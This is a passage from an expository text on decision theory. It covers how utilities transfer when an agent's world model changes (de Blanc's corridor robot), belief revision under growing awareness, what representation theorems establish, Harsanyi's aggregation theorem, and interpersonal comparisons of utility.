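He instead translates each new state *x* into old ones. A mapping gives the probability *φ*(*s*|*x*) that *x* corresponds to the old state *s*, and the value of *x* is the average

*U*′(*x*) = ∑ *φ*(*s*|*x*) · *U*(*s*).

To choose the mapping, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations between the old and new models, one in each direction, that preserve predictions as well as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, use that model to predict the result of an action, and translate the result back, it should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for predictions about what the agent will see.

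In his example, a robot believes that a corridor has four squares, and discovers that it has five. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. A computer search found several locally best pairs of translations. In the best pair, the middle square corresponds about equally to the second and third old squares:

| New square | Old square | Value if only the right end counts | Value if the old squares were worth 0, 1, 2, 3 |
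|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

De Blanc's robot wants only to stand at the right end, and the translation gives the natural answer. The last column applies the same mapping to a robot that values each square more than the one to its left. The mapping makes the gaps between neighbouring squares' values unequal, though they were equal before. If the robot cared about what fraction of the corridor it had covered, the squares should perhaps be worth 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. If it cared about the number of steps from the left end, they should be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the old corridor of four squares, the same numbers fit both goals.

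Sometimes de Blanc's criteria can't select a mapping. Suppose four rooms that look alike form a ring, and the robot wants to be in one particular room. De Blanc requires the mapping to depend only on the models' structure, not on the labels of their states. Turning the ring by one room preserves every prediction, so there are four equally good mappings. Each puts the goal room in a different place. Averaging over them gives every room the same value and removes the goal. To keep the goal, the robot needs information besides the structure, such as a record of which room it was in when it changed models.

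### Noticing new possibilities

People can also keep their old vocabulary and discover that it left something out. Economists and philosophers call this *growing awareness*. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose rules for what should stay the same. In one of their examples, Columbus sets out for India without considering that he might find a new continent. We can add some numbers:

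| | Value | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches India | 10 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Turns back | 4 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Sinks | 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Finds a continent | 20 | not considered | 0.20 |

One of Karni and Vierø's axioms, *invariant risk preferences*, requires the ranking of lotteries over the old outcomes to stay the same, so the numbers 10, 4 and 0 can stay. Another requires acts that differ only in the old states to keep their order. Given the usual axioms of expected utility, the old states must then keep their relative probabilities. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because it adds possibilities and scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating rules out possibilities and scales up the rest.

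The axioms don't supply the value or probability of the new outcome, so Columbus needs new comparisons to find them. If reaching India is as good for him as an even chance of finding a continent or sinking, the continent gets 20. The ranking of acts can also change. The revision raises the value of the voyage from 4 to 7.2, so if staying at home is worth 5, he should now sail.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue that the probability rule isn't a general requirement of rationality. Suppose you see your partner going into your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late. You conclude that the two are having an affair and aren't just warm friends. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship, although you had already considered both.

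A defender of the rule could say that you first notice the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason for the second step, since you receive no further evidence. The defence also makes the rule less useful, because you would follow it only until you thought about what the new possibility meant.

Another of their examples raises a similar problem for values. You are choosing whether to go to the cinema, and you know the film will be in French or German. Then you realise that the difficulty of the language also matters, because your language skills are poor. Suppose you valued a French film at 6 and a German one at 5.5. You now value an easy French film at 8 and a hard one at 2, and think them equally likely, so a French film is worth 5. If a German film is still worth 5.5, your ranking has reversed. De Blanc's method would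 give both kinds of French film the old value of 6 if it translated both as "French film".

Karni and Vierø can reply that outcomes are supposed to be complete descriptions, and "a French film" wasn't one. Their axiom about lotteries is plausible for complete descriptions. But someone who hasn't thought of a relevant difference can't tell that her descriptions are incomplete, so she can't know in advance which of her values will change.

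### Old possibilities with two names

*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives two cases that are a problem even for restricted versions of the probability rule. In the first, Bob is a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or a tenant, and Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you give "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" a probability of 1/2 each. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

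If "landlord" and "tenant" keep their ratio, each stays at 1/2. If "landlord" and "Bob" also keep theirs, Bob stays at 1/2, which leaves nothing for the other tenant. It seems more natural to reduce the landlord and Bob equally, for example to 0.4 each, leaving 0.2 for the other tenant.

In the second case, you toss a fair coin and think tails always shows a lion, so "tails" and "lion" both get 1/2. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 1/2, and only the lion should lose probability. The logical relations are the same as in the first case, with heads in place of the landlord, tails in place of a tenant and the lion in place of Bob. So no rule that uses only those relations and the old probabilities can give the right answer in both cases.

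*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) responds by dividing the change into two stages. People first revise their set of possibilities and then extend their beliefs to it. In the coin case, we could identify the old possibility with "tails" and divide it into lion and Stonehenge. In the shower case, we could identify the old possibility with "Bob" and add the other tenant as a separate one. Keeping the old ratios then works in both cases. But somebody still has to decide what each old possibility corresponds to, and as with the robot in the ring of rooms, the old numbers don't determine this.

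Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalized the theory so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old states.

### Expecting to notice more

People often suspect that they have overlooked something. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that this suspicion restricts what people may prefer now. If the only change you expect is to become more aware, you shouldn't predict that your ranking of two acts will reverse. "Predict" here refers to the average of the values you might later assign, not the most likely value.

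For example, suppose staying at home is worth 5 to you. You expect that once you have considered all the possible kinds of weather, a day at the beach will be worth either 10 (probability 0.4) or 4 (probability 0.6). The average is 6.4, so you should prefer the beach now, even though you will probably change your mind. If you can wait and then choose the better option, you can expect 0.4 · 10 + 0.6 · 5 = 7, so you have no reason to commit yourself now.

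Now suppose you value the beach at 6.4 but are sure you will value it at 4 once you are more aware. You would then give something up to stop yourself from staying at home later, and so to act on less knowledge. Steele and Stefánsson think this is irrational if nothing else about you is going to change. They don't apply the principle to experiences that might transform a person's basic values.

Even possibilities that nobody has thought of can get a number. Someone might prefer a new way of cooling the climate in every situation she can describe, but still reject it overall. Steele and Stefánsson would explain this by saying that she assigns a low value to "something I haven't thought of" if the world adopts the technology. Karni and Vierø (2014) give axioms under which choices reveal such utilities, even for outcomes that may turn out not to exist. Such a number expresses her attitude to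 surprises in general, so once she learns what the surprise is, she still has to compare it with the outcomes she already knows.

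## What representation theorems do and do not establish

Suppose the traveller's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and we have worked out that Bangkok's utility is 3/4. People have used the theorem to support three different claims about such numbers:

- *Definition.* Having certain beliefs and values consists in having the preferences that the numbers represent.
- *Justification.* We ought to maximise expected utility, because rational preferences satisfy the axioms.
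- *Measurement.* The numbers show how good things are, which was already a fact before anyone asked about lotteries.

The theorem proves only that some numbers have averages that match her ranking, so each claim needs a further argument.

### The same preferences with different beliefs

Philosophers usually defend the first two claims with a theorem like Savage's, which derives beliefs as well as values from preferences. But as Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), the same preferences also fit beliefs that break the laws of probability.

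In his example, degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. If *p* is the ordinary probability of a proposition, the degree of belief is *b* = 9*p* + 1. The traveller was 75% confident that the rail strike would end in time. On this scale, she believes that it will to degree 7.75 and that it won't to degree 3.25. These add up to 11 rather than 10, the degree for certainty, so *b* is not a probability function.

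The rule for valuing acts changes too. For each event, we multiply the outcome's value by *b* and then subtract the outcome's value once. With Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, the trip that depends on the strike is worth

(7.75 · 1 − 1) + (3.25 · 0 − 0) = 6.75.

Bangkok is certain, so it is worth 10 · 0.75 − 0.75 = 6.75, and she is indifferent, as before. Since *bu* − *u* = 9*pu*, every act gets nine times its expected utility, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if we have decided to look for probabilities and combine them with values by the expected utility rule.

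One reaction is to treat as real only what all such rival functions have in common. On the usual reading of Zynda, this leaves only comparisons. On this view, the traveller is more confident that the strike will end than that it won't, but it makes no sense to say that she is *much* more confident. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that this leaves too little. If you could stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien, you would choose without thinking, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The obvious explanation is that your degrees of belief are far apart in the first case and close together in the second.

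### When two representations say the same thing

A better reply is that Zynda's numbers don't describe different beliefs. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, compares them with an unusual way of recording length. Suppose we write down 2 to the power of a rod's length in metres. Rods of 2 and 3 metres get 4 and 8, and the rod we make by joining them gets 32, which is 4 · 8. Joining now corresponds to multiplication instead of addition, but the rods are the same. We would have to rewrite every law of physics that involves length, and the rewritten laws would make the same predictions. We wouldn't conclude from this that lengths have only an order.

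Elliott's *structural realism* treats beliefs in the same way. On this view, beliefs and values are real psychological quantities that help to cause preferences, and many different sets of numbers can represent them. Roughly, two theories describe the same states of mind if we can convert the numbers for beliefs by one fixed rule and the numbers for values by another, and every combination of beliefs and values still goes with the same preferences. Each rule must depend only on the number being converted. Zynda's example meets this condition, because the rule for beliefs is "multiply by 9 and add 1" and the values stay as they are.

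The two explanations of the ice-cream vendor's bets describe different states of mind, although they lead to exactly the same choices. Making rain twice as likely as fine weather changed the value of $50 from 1 to 3/2 in fine weather and from 1 to 3/4 in rain, and no fixed rule for converting values can turn 1 into both numbers.

Two people with different degrees of belief can also value an option equally because their attitudes to risk differ. Suppose somebody believes to degree 0.87 that the strike will end, but squares her degrees of belief before using them as weights, as in Buchak's theory. Since 0.87² is about 0.75, she values the trip as the traveller does. On the most natural reading, she is more confident than the traveller and more cautious. Elliott mentions another reading, on which belief in the simpler theory's sense combines her degree of belief with her caution, but even then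 0.87 describes only one component of it.

Structural realism therefore defends the numbers against Zynda's example, but it doesn't save the definition of beliefs and values in terms of preferences. If different beliefs and values can produce the same preferences, having those preferences can't be the same thing as having a particular set of beliefs and values. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* therefore looks for a different kind of theorem, one that would show, on a realist reading, that the probabilities represent the agent's confidence.

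### Can preferences define beliefs and values?

Meacham and Weisberg object more generally to the definition because representing something in a certain way doesn't make it so. We can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences the same. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he prefers to keep her safe and acts accordingly. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and values.

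One could reply that such a case is impossible, because desires and preferences can't come apart so completely. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply adds a claim about psychology to the theorem, and that we need a reason to believe it. If it is an empirical claim about actual people, the evidence is against it:

- Many people violate the axioms, as in Allais's paradox.
- Many would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer.
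- Beliefs affect preferences alongside many other influences. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid touching one.

We could fit some of this behaviour by counting every impulse and habit as part of a person's utility. But utility would then be only "the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and we could no longer say that an impulse had kept somebody from getting what she wanted.

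Other theories at the same level of abstraction fit people's choices better than expected utility does, which is a problem for the weaker claim that expected utility is approximately right. Another weaker claim is that it would be right for people who satisfied all the axioms. This is a guess, because nobody has observed such people, and they might have reached the same preferences by some other rule.

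Alternatively, we could stipulate that "belief" and "utility" mean whatever the theorem assigns. A stipulation can't be false, but most of us would then have no beliefs or utilities, since we violate the axioms. The advice to maximise expected utility would also become useless, because anyone who had utilities in this sense would follow it automatically, and it wouldn't apply to anyone else.

*Interpretivists* see less of a gap between how people are represented and what they actually believe and value. Patrick Maher, for example, holds that attributing probabilities and utilities to people is essentially a way of interpreting their preferences. On this view, to have certain beliefs and values is just to be best interpreted as having them, so there is no further fact that the best interpretation could get wrong. If Holmes would protect Adler in every possible choice, it is hard to say what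 his desire to harm her amounts to.

This is more plausible for Holmes than for the vendor. An interpretivist who looks only at preferences has to say that nothing distinguishes a vendor who thinks rain is twice as likely from one who doesn't. But the two would give different answers if asked about the weather, and one would be more surprised to see the sun. Interpretivists can allow for this by requiring the best interpretation to fit what people say, feel and expect as well as what they choose. That seems the most defensible version of the view, but it no longer uses the theorem as a definition, because preferences are only one kind of evidence and the interpretation that fits them best may not be the best overall.

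### Do the theorems justify maximising expected utility?

The argument for the second claim has two premises: our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as maximising expected utility. It concludes that we ought to maximise expected utility. Money pumps, if they work, support only the first premise, but the problem is the inference from the premises to the conclusion.

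Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Jones would get the most expected utility from drinking a glass of old malt whisky, but prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences may still fit the axioms, since a puritan who maximises expected utility could have the same ones. If they do, Jones has done everything the premises require, even though he has acted against his own beliefs and desires.

We could close the gap by assuming that whenever the theorem gives a unique representation, that representation describes the agent's actual beliefs and values. But this assumption again lacks evidence if it is an empirical claim, and makes the conclusion trivial if it is a definition.

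The philosopher David Christensen instead proposes the norm that if you are more confident of one thing than of another, you ought to prefer to stake a good prize on the first. He hoped this would show that degrees of belief ought to be probabilities. But the norm concerns only the order of the beliefs, and many different assignments of numbers preserve that order. If we replace each probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, then 0.75 becomes 2 and 0.25 becomes about −0.67. These numbers satisfy the norm just as well, though one is negative and so cannot be a probability.

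A more modest conclusion is that we ought to act *as if* we were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg accept that this follows, but think it makes the theorem redundant, because it only repeats the premise that our preferences should satisfy the axioms. That seems too dismissive, because it isn't obvious without a proof that every ranking that satisfies the axioms has the form of an average. Someone who accepts the axioms learns from the theorem what she is committed to, though she doesn't get a further reason to accept them.

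### Expected utility without a representation theorem

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, reverses the order of explanation. He starts with an agent who already has probabilities and values, and asks what she ought to prefer. Two principles do most of the work:

- *Dominance.* If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, prefer it.
- *Trade-offs.* Suppose one act is better than another by some amount in one set of states, worse by the same amount in an equally probable set, and equally good everywhere else. Then be indifferent between them.

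A coin toss yields 3 units of value on heads and nothing on tails, and the alternative is 1 unit for certain. The second principle lets us move 1.5 units from heads to tails without making the toss better or worse. The toss then yields 1.5 units in both states, which is more than 1, so the original toss is better than the certain unit. In this case, the two principles imply that the act with the higher expected utility is better.

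Unequal probabilities require only one extra step. If an act yields 4 units with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, we divide the remaining probability into three events of probability 1/4 each and move 1 unit to each event. The act is then as good as 1 unit for certain. Easwaran proves that the method favors whichever act has the higher expected utility, as long as the acts are defined on the same states, their values have upper and lower limits, and events can be divided into less probable ones.

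It also ranks some acts that expected utility can't. In the St Petersburg game, somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ units if this takes *n* tosses. The game's expected utility is infinite, and it stays infinite if we add a separate toss that wins 3 units on heads and loses 1 on tails, so the usual calculation doesn't show that the addition is an improvement. But moving 1.5 units from heads to tails turns the added toss into a gain of 1.5 or 0.5, and the combined gamble is then better than the original game in every state.

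Easwaran's agent can't be in Jones's position without violating a norm, because the principles determine what she should prefer given her actual beliefs and values. But the approach depends mostly on the principle about trade-offs, which Buchak would reject. On her view, a cautious person may care more about an extra 1.5 units when the coin has landed badly. Easwaran suggests that a modified principle could accommodate Buchak's theory. His approach therefore makes the disputed assumption explicit but doesn't settle the dispute over Allais's choices.

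He also takes the sizes of differences in value as given. He leaves open what makes one difference as large as another, and concedes that the answer might eventually rely on representation theorems after all. Another possible answer is that people compare the differences directly, if they can really do so.

### Do the numbers measure goodness?

The third claim concerns those differences. Suppose C is better than B and B is better than A, and B is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. If we set A at 0 and C at 1, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives B 0.5. It is tempting to conclude that B is halfway between A and C in goodness. But we can account for the same ranking in another way:

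| | A | B | C | Even chance of A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account: goodness | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | average 0.5 |
| Second account: goodness | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | average 0.5 |
| Second account: square root of goodness | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | average 0.5 |

On the first account, a lottery is better when the average goodness of its prizes is higher. On the second, it is better when the average square root of their goodness is higher, so uneven prizes count against a lottery. The second account puts B only a quarter of the way from A to C, which makes the step from B to C three times the step from A to B. The two accounts still rank all lotteries the same way, because the square root of a prize's goodness on the second account always equals its goodness on the first.

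By Elliott's test, the second account could be the first in a different notation, since a fixed rule (squaring) translates the values. The two differ in substance only if amounts of goodness mean something apart from their role in ranking lotteries. Whether they do is central to a long dispute about utilitarianism.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham told the legislator to add up everyone's pleasures and pains, but didn't say why adding was the right way to combine them. In 1955 Harsanyi offered a justification. His *aggregation theorem* applies to a fixed population and has three conditions:

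- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is a *Pareto* condition.)

So we can represent the overall ranking by the expected sum of individual utilities, if we choose a suitable unit for each person's utility.

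An example with two people shows why the result is a sum. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a utility of 0 or 1. One lottery gives even chances of (1, 0) and (0, 1), with Ann's utility listed first. Another gives even chances of (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each person has an expected utility of 1/2 in both lotteries, so both lotteries are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob. By the Pareto condition, they are equally good overall. If *U* is the overall value, then

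½*U*(1, 0) + ½*U*(0, 1) = ½*U*(1, 1) + ½*U*(0, 0).

If we set *U*(0, 0) to 0, then *U*(1, 1) = *U*(1, 0) + *U*(0, 1), so the value of both people doing well is the sum of the values of each doing well alone.

In the example, the first lottery is certain to leave one person better off than the other, while the second is certain to leave them equally well off. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may prefer the second, and so has a reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. The theorem also doesn't show how to compare Ann's well-being with Bob's, because its units are whichever ones fit the overall ranking.

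### Is it a theorem about utilitarianism?

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection. Utilitarians want to maximise total *well-being*, but the theorem concerns total von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her well-being, as in the second account of A, B and C. We must choose between these options:

| | Well-being | Total well-being | Utility | Total utility |
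|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Equal | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 |

A utilitarian would choose the first option, but the second has the higher sum of utilities. Harsanyi's formula then gives priority to the worse-off, which many utilitarians reject. Sen concluded that Harsanyi's results had little to do with utilitarianism, and called one of them "primarily a representation theorem". According to the economists Fleurbaey and Mongin, those who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse this criticism without examining it further.

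Broome defends Harsanyi by arguing that differences in goodness get their meaning from how we weigh them against each other, for example in lotteries. As in Ramsey's method, if B is exactly as good as a coin toss between A and C, the possible gain from A to B makes up for the possible loss from C to B. That is a good reason to call the two differences equal, which puts B at 0.5 on a scale where A is 0 and C is 1.

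In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers a proposal of this kind by Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that it rightly points to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't accept that it provides the normative support Harsanyi needs.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves calls this objection "a semantic storm in a teacup" and questions its assumption that "well-being" already had a precise scale, which Harsanyi confused with utility. She tentatively argues that, before decision theory, people's use of "well-being" didn't settle which of several scales it referred to. They could say that one life went better than another, but not whether B was at 0.5 or at 0.25. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to use lotteries to make the word precise and to ask whether utilitarianism,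 understood in that way, was true.

If she is right, some disagreements between utilitarians and supporters of priority for the worse-off are less deep than they look, because someone who adds the square roots of well-being on one scale is adding well-being on another. The two sides still disagree about which option to choose, and the disagreement with those who reject the Pareto condition because they care about equality also remains.

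Greaves's argument is weaker if people can judge differences in well-being without thinking about lotteries. The cautious traveller seemed able to do this. She judged the steps between the five cities to be equal, yet wanted a 9/10 chance of Cardiff before she would give up Bangkok. If judgements like hers are stable and consistent with one another, the word "well-being" already had a scale, and we can ask whether Harsanyi's utilities match it. If they vary with how we ask, as the prices people put on gambles do, Greaves's view is more attractive.

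### Values as magnitudes

Realists about measurement hold that lengths exist in addition to long things. On their view, the length two metres would exist even if nothing were two metres long, and the number 2 represents that length when the unit is the metre. *Realism about value magnitudes* extends this to value. It holds that one thing is better than another because it has a greater value, and that numbers represent those values.

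Talking about degrees of value makes sense of some comparisons that are otherwise awkward. "I could have been a better person" means that I could have had a greater degree of goodness than I have, not that I could have been better than myself. We can also say that animals have more value according to one moral theory than according to another. This compares the values that two theories assign, so it doesn't belong to either theory's ranking.

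The axioms of extensive measurement also become easier to satisfy, because they apply to values instead of the things that have them. Two people don't combine into a larger person, but their values can be combined. Collecting more copies of a rare stamp makes it less rare, so we can't measure its value that way. But we can combine its value with an equal value, and anything with the resulting value is twice as good as the stamp. Combining values also provides a zero, as combining rods does for length.

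Organic unities are no obstacle either, because the realist can follow Moore and assign the whole a further value of its own, which combines with the values of its parts in the usual way.

The most obvious problem with the theory is the number of abstract objects it requires. It needs a value for every possible degree of goodness, whether or not anything has it, and perhaps a separate set of values for each kind, such as moral and aesthetic. The theory also takes facts about which values combine into which as basic, and it isn't clear how we could discover them. Even lengths raise this problem. We can join rods of 3 and 4 metres end to end to span 7 metres, or at a right angle, so that their far ends are 5 metres apart. Only the first seems the natural way to add lengths, but it is hard to explain why. We could combine things that have value in lotteries or one after another in a life, and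 neither way is as clearly the natural choice.

The theory also conflicts with some accounts of what value is. If being better means being what one ought to prefer, and preference is only a disposition to choose, then value does not come in degrees. Realism alone also doesn't guarantee that all values are comparable, so the student's difficulty with law and music might remain.

For those who accept that goodness comes in amounts, representation theorems can help to measure it. A mercury thermometer measures temperature only because mercury expands in a regular way as it warms. Similarly, lotteries measure goodness only if their ranking depends on the goodness of their prizes in a known way. Suppose the ranking gives B a reading of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a lottery's goodness is the average goodness of its prizes, 0.5 is correct. If lotteries are instead ranked by the average square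 root of their prizes' goodness, we must square the reading, and the correct number is 0.25. The theorem shows how to get from the ranking to the readings, but we need other evidence, such as direct comparisons of differences in goodness, to find out which rule holds.

If the cautious traveller's values are real magnitudes and she meant both answers to measure how good Bangkok is for her, 0.9 and 0.75 can't both be right. Someone who defines value by lotteries would have to say that 0.9 is correct and that her judgements about the steps were about something other than value.

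## Deciding which numbers to assign

If a ranking of lotteries satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so does the reverse ranking. It is still complete and transitive. Independence holds because adding the same chance of a third lottery to two lotteries still doesn't change their order, and continuity holds if we swap *p* and 1 − *p*. The new utilities are the old ones multiplied by −1. For example, if a ranking that gives a day of pleasure 1, a dreamless day 0 and a day of agony −3 satisfies the axioms, so does one that gives them −1, 0 and 3.

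Savage's axioms and Bolker's also still hold when we reverse every preference. Harsanyi's Pareto condition links what is good overall to what is good for each person, but it still holds if we reverse the personal rankings along with the overall one. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) describes the usual assumption in decision theory that someone may prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger and still be fully rational, as long as her preferences fit the axioms.

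Anyone who wants the numbers to express goodness needs a view about what is good. They also have to decide how one person's units compare with another's, whether value has a limit, and what to do if they are unsure which theory of value is right.

### What is good, and how much it counts

The simplest view is *hedonism*, on which only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad. Multiplying intensity by duration seems to give hedonists their numbers almost directly, but Thomas Hurka shows in *Value Theory* that they still have decisions to make. Bentham treated a pain as exactly as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good. Others think the pain is worse, or that very intense pains count for more than their intensity suggests. Suppose a doctor can relieve either one person's pain of intensity 10 or two people's pains of intensity 5.5 each. Adding the intensities favours helping the two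 people (11 against 10), while adding the squares of the intensities favours helping the one (100 against 60.5).

The main objections to hedonism come from particular cases. Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that stimulates the brain to give people the pleasure of any activity without the activity. Hedonism implies that a life on the machine could be ideal, which many people find repellent. Malicious pleasure, one of Moore's examples of an organic unity, is another such case.

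*Desire theories* hold that what is good for someone is getting what she wants. At the end of his life Freud refused painkillers so that he could think clearly, and on a desire theory he may have been right to. These theories also suggest getting the numbers by finding out what people would risk or give up for something. But they need restrictions. If satisfying any desire made a life better, people could improve their lives by strongly desiring that grass be green. And if somebody really wants to spend her life on the machine, a desire theory implies that she should.

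*Pluralists* add other goods, such as knowledge, achievement and virtue, and then need to weigh them against each other. They usually do this by consulting judgements about cases. Suppose a life's value is its pleasure plus *w* times its knowledge, and consider four lives:

| | Pleasure | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| On the machine | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 60 | 20 |
| Learned, in constant pain | −80 | 30 |
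| Contented and ignorant | 10 | 0 |

If the ordinary life is better than the one on the machine, 60 + 20*w* is more than 100, so *w* is above 2. If the contented life is better than the learned one, −80 + 30*w* is less than 10, so *w* is below 3. More cases might narrow the range. If no weight fits them all, the pluralist has to give up a judgement or change the formula, perhaps by adding an interaction term for pleasure that depends on an illusion.

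The weight *w* depends on the units in which we measure knowledge, so a weight above 1 doesn't mean that knowledge is a greater good than pleasure. If we make those units a quarter as large, every knowledge score is four times as high and *w* falls to between 0.5 and 0.75. Hurka concludes that one good can be "greater" than another only in a looser sense, for example if most people should spend most of their time pursuing it.

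We can limit some weights by judgement, without surveying lives. Compassion for someone's pain is good, but it would be odd to think that pain together with compassion is better than neither. Compassion must therefore be less good than the pain is bad, though it can still count for a lot. If a virtuous attitude is worth half as much as its object, pursuing ten units of pleasure for somebody else adds five units to one's own life, more than one unit of pleasure for oneself would.

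Philosophers disagree about how far to trust such judgements. A hedonist can say that people recoil from the machine because they are attached to the lives they have, and that this attachment is not evidence about value. Hurka agrees that a simpler theory is better, other things being equal, but denies that simplicity justifies ignoring values that seem compelling. That seems reasonable, but a pluralist can fit any verdicts by adding enough interaction terms, so the judgements test a theory only if it has fewer adjustable weights than there are cases.

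### One person's unit and another's

Suppose a park is worth 1 to Ann and nothing to Bob, while a library is worth 0.6 to Bob and nothing to Ann. The park has the higher total. But if these are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, we can double Bob's without changing the preferences they represent, and then the library has the higher total. To add the numbers, we need a reason to treat Ann's 1 as equal to Bob's 1.

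Economists often assume that such a reason exists and that well-being has a ratio scale common to everybody. They require that multiplying everyone's number by the same amount never changes which distribution of well-being is better. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, explains the rule's appeal. If one "util" equals ten "shmutils", it can't matter which unit we use, just as it doesn't matter whether we weigh things in grams or kilograms.

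But the rule excludes several serious moral theories. Under *critical-level utilitarianism*, adding a person makes the world better only if her well-being is above some positive level. If that level is 5, adding someone at 1 makes things worse. Multiplying everyone's well-being by ten raises her to 10, so adding her then makes things better. The rule also excludes theories that give extra weight to people below a threshold, and any theory that gives priority to the worse-off over the whole range from terrible lives to good ones.

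Nebel thinks the rule confuses two things, making everyone ten times better off and measuring them in units a tenth as large. We can tell these apart if we assign people quantities with units, such as "5 utils", instead of bare numbers. The critical level is then a quantity too, so it changes along with everything else when we convert the units:

| | Added person | Critical level | Does adding her improve the world? |
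|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1 util | 5 utils | no |
| Same case, smaller units | 10 shmutils | 50 shmutils | no |
| Everyone ten times better off | 10 utils | 5 utils | yes |

A formula in physics can contain a particular quantity without requiring a particular unit. If a tree doubles in height every year, its height after a time *t* is its original height multiplied by 2 to the power *t*/(1 year), and *t* can be measured in any unit of time. Similarly, a moral theory with a critical level contains a particular amount of well-being. Nebel grants that the theory would be simpler without one, but doesn't think this is enough to reject it.

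In *Ethics without numbers* (2023), Nebel assigns each person a *value* instead of a number. A value is the degree to which something is good for that person, and two people's well-being is comparable if their values come from the same set. A theory can then give one level of well-being a special role even if values can only be ranked. Similarly, a rock collector can accept only minerals above a certain hardness, although the Mohs scale just ranks minerals by hardness.

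This is a convincing answer to the argument from units, but it doesn't provide a way to find out whether Ann's well-being is the same as Bob's.

### A common measuring stick

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit outside both people. Their idea generalises a familiar one from economics. If an extra pound always adds exactly 1 to everybody's utility, whatever else they have, we can treat the utilities as measured in pounds. The unit doesn't have to be money. It can be any family of changes *φ*ₜ to the state of society, where *φ*ₜ means "add *t* units", adding nothing changes nothing, and adding *s* units and then *t* has the same effect as adding *s* + *t*. People's utilities are comparable if there is one such family for which

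*u*(*φ*ₜ(*x*)) = *u*(*x*) + *t*

for every person's utility function *u*, every state *x* and every amount *t* that can be added to it.

Such a unit has to be good for everyone, so none exists if, in some state, every change that benefits Ann harms Bob. For smooth utility functions that meet a mild regularity condition, Caradonna and Raines show that such a unit exists if and only if, in every state, some direction of change raises everybody's utility at the same positive rate.

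They then prove that a planner must add up the utilities if she relies only on comparisons this unit supports, treats people alike, ranks any two options using only the utilities of those two options, and prefers an option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. This gives a reason to treat the numbers as being in one unit, which is part of what Bentham's method lacked.

Unfortunately, there may be several suitable units. Suppose Ann thinks one park is as good as two libraries, and Bob thinks one library is as good as three parks. Both always want more of each:

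| | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unit: one park* | | | |
| A new park | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A new library | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| *Unit: one library* | | | |
| A new park | 2 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| A new library | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The library is better when we measure value in parks, but changing the unit to libraries makes the park better. Both sets of numbers fit the two people's rankings, and each uses a common unit.

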